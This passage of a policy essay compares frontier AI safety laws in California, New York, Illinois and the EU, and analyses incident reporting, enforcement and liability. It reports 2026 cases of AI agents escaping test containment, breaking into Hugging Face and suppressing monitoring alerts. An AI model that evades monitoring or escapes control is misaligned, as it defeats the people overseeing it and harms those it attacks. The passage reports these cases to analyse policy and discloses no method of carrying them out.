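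The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The auditors will check whether a developer has complied with its own framework, so a developer could pass by complying with a weak one.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
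|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Testing | What the developer's framework promises | Required by the Act | What the framework promises | What the framework promises |
| Results | Public summary | Report to the AI Office, and a public summary where needed (code) | Public summary | Public summary |
| Effort | Only the role of outside evaluators | Methods and resources, to the AI Office (code) | No general duty | No general duty |
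| Incidents | To a state agency within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | To the AI Office without undue delay; the code sets deadlines | To a state office within 72 hours | To a state agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at immediate risk |
| Outside audits | None | Outside evaluations, with exceptions (code) | None | Annual |
| Redactions | Trade secrets, security and legal limits, with reasons | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards, in the public summary (code) | Similar to California | Public sees a redacted audit summary |
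| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General can sue |

California's redaction rule helps outsiders interpret omissions from published reports. A developer that removes something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, and a regulator can later check whether the stated reason was genuine.

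Outsiders learn much less about models that stay inside a company. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The requirement also covers only assessments a developer has done, so a developer whose framework promised few assessments would have little to send.

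CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in several states and abroad, on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. If so, companies' own promises will determine much of what the public learns about their tests. A company that may be penalized for breaking its promises has a reason to keep them vague.

### Incidents that the law doesn't reach

Outsiders would have learned little about the break-ins of 2026 from the incident rule in California's SB 53. Under the rule, unauthorised access to a model's files or a developer's loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The rule also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody died when AI models broke into Hugging Face or the companies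 in Irregular's tests. Some of the OpenAI cases might count as deception, but a developer could argue that its agents' behaviour did not raise the risk enough.

The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that the law doesn't define "discover". One OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May 2026 that senior leaders still didn't know about in July. If discovery means senior staff know, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report. A company that never searches its old logs may never discover anything, so a duty to report incidents can discourage log reviews, just as a duty to publish results can discourage tests.

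Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may not learn which company it was. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised totals. Outsiders can use it to estimate how common serious incidents are, but not to interpret a particular developer's silence.

### Enforcement in the first year

A duty to disclose works only if the government can sometimes find out what a company knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can, because officials can compel testimony and demand documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who work on these risks if they report violations, and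 it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel.

The penalty is also small next to what a developer can gain by hiding a hazard. In the running example, if complete trust is worth $1 billion and outsiders believe that everyone obeys the law, concealing a finding is worth $800 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million. If outsiders think many developers break the rule, they will again suspect that silent developers are hiding a finding. The duty will then have little effect and discourage little testing.

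Within weeks, in February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes companies for writing the standards that others judge them by. After the Hugging Face attack, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI model involved appeared to have met the framework's definition of Critical, which should have halted development until stronger safeguards were in place.

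California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, perhaps because the attack falls outside that law's definition of an incident.

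Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. He also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has shared information and will continue to. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit became public.

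The count shows that a government can learn much more than a company voluntarily reports. In September, OpenAI published six earlier cases and acknowledged that there were others. The figure of more than 80 came out only after the Attorney General used his legal powers, and even he had not obtained the details.

### Proposals to change California's law

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues examine how to put that approach into practice. They regard the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy. They also think California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Some choices remain open, including how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should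 sort through incident reports. One contributor has since joined the state agency that receives those reports, and others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had included outside audits in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. In February 2026 he predicted such audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027 whether to change which models and companies the law covers.

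Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues against expanding the law. It credits the law with leaving companies free to experiment by relying on disclosure and incident reports instead of rigid technical requirements. This concern is reasonable for fixed tests, which could end up like the bicycle-brake rule, but it is a weaker objection to making developers report how hard they looked for safety problems, since they could still choose their own methods. The federal government may settle the matter by overriding state laws, which President Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought to replace with a uniform national policy.

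### Does knowing about a hazard increase liability?

Lawsuits also affect whether developers test for risks. Polinsky and Shavell show that under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, a duty to disclose makes no difference. Consumers know they will receive full compensation, so they ignore the risk when deciding what to buy, and the firm gains nothing by hiding it. The firm still wants to know the risk so it can set its price. In the $25 million example, a test would be worth $1 million to the firm whether or not disclosure is mandatory.

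Under a negligence rule, a firm pays damages only if it took less care than the law requires. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms take enough care to avoid paying, so consumers bear the harm, and the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure matters as much as it does without liability.

The result for strict liability depends on full compensation, which is implausible for the worst AI hazards. A pandemic could cause far more damage than any developer could pay for, and most victims would not be the developer's customers. People also want to know about a danger so that they can protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell find that a strictly liable firm has a reason to disclose even bad news when customers can take precautions and lose their claims if they don't, because careful customers cost it less.

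Developers often worry that a record of a known hazard will make a court more likely to rule against them. Suppose a victim's chance of winning is 90% if the developer knew about the hazard, 30% if it never looked and 10% if a thorough search missed it. Let D be the damages from a hazardous system.

| What the developer does | Expected damages |
|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 0.060D |
| Looks and fixes what it finds | 0.006D, plus the cost of repairs |
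| Looks and releases the system whatever it finds | 0.132D |

Testing more than doubles expected damages for a developer that would release the system despite finding a problem, but cuts them by 90% for one that would fix the problem. The test record therefore adds legal risk mainly for companies that don't act on it. Courts could remove the advantage of not testing by being harder on developers that skip their tests. With these numbers, that advantage over testing and releasing anyway would disappear once victims of untested systems won about two-thirds of their cases. A published framework might help victims win by showing which tests the company itself considered necessary.

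The suits against OpenAI contain accusations of both kinds. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that the state accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and that it "ignored or missed" signs of their escape. Looking less closely would not have protected OpenAI from the second charge.

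Voluntary disclosures can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Associated Press reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. He also cited a later research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may decide to write and publish less. But OpenAI would have had to explain this attack anyway, because the victim had reported it first.

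California's suit could also make some kinds of testing riskier for the developer. Bonta objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, but testers often need to do this to measure what a model can do. The harm in this case came from a test environment that failed to contain the agents. Penalties for poor containment would give developers a reason to build safer test environments, whereas penalties for removing safeguards would make it safer for them to run tests that detect less.
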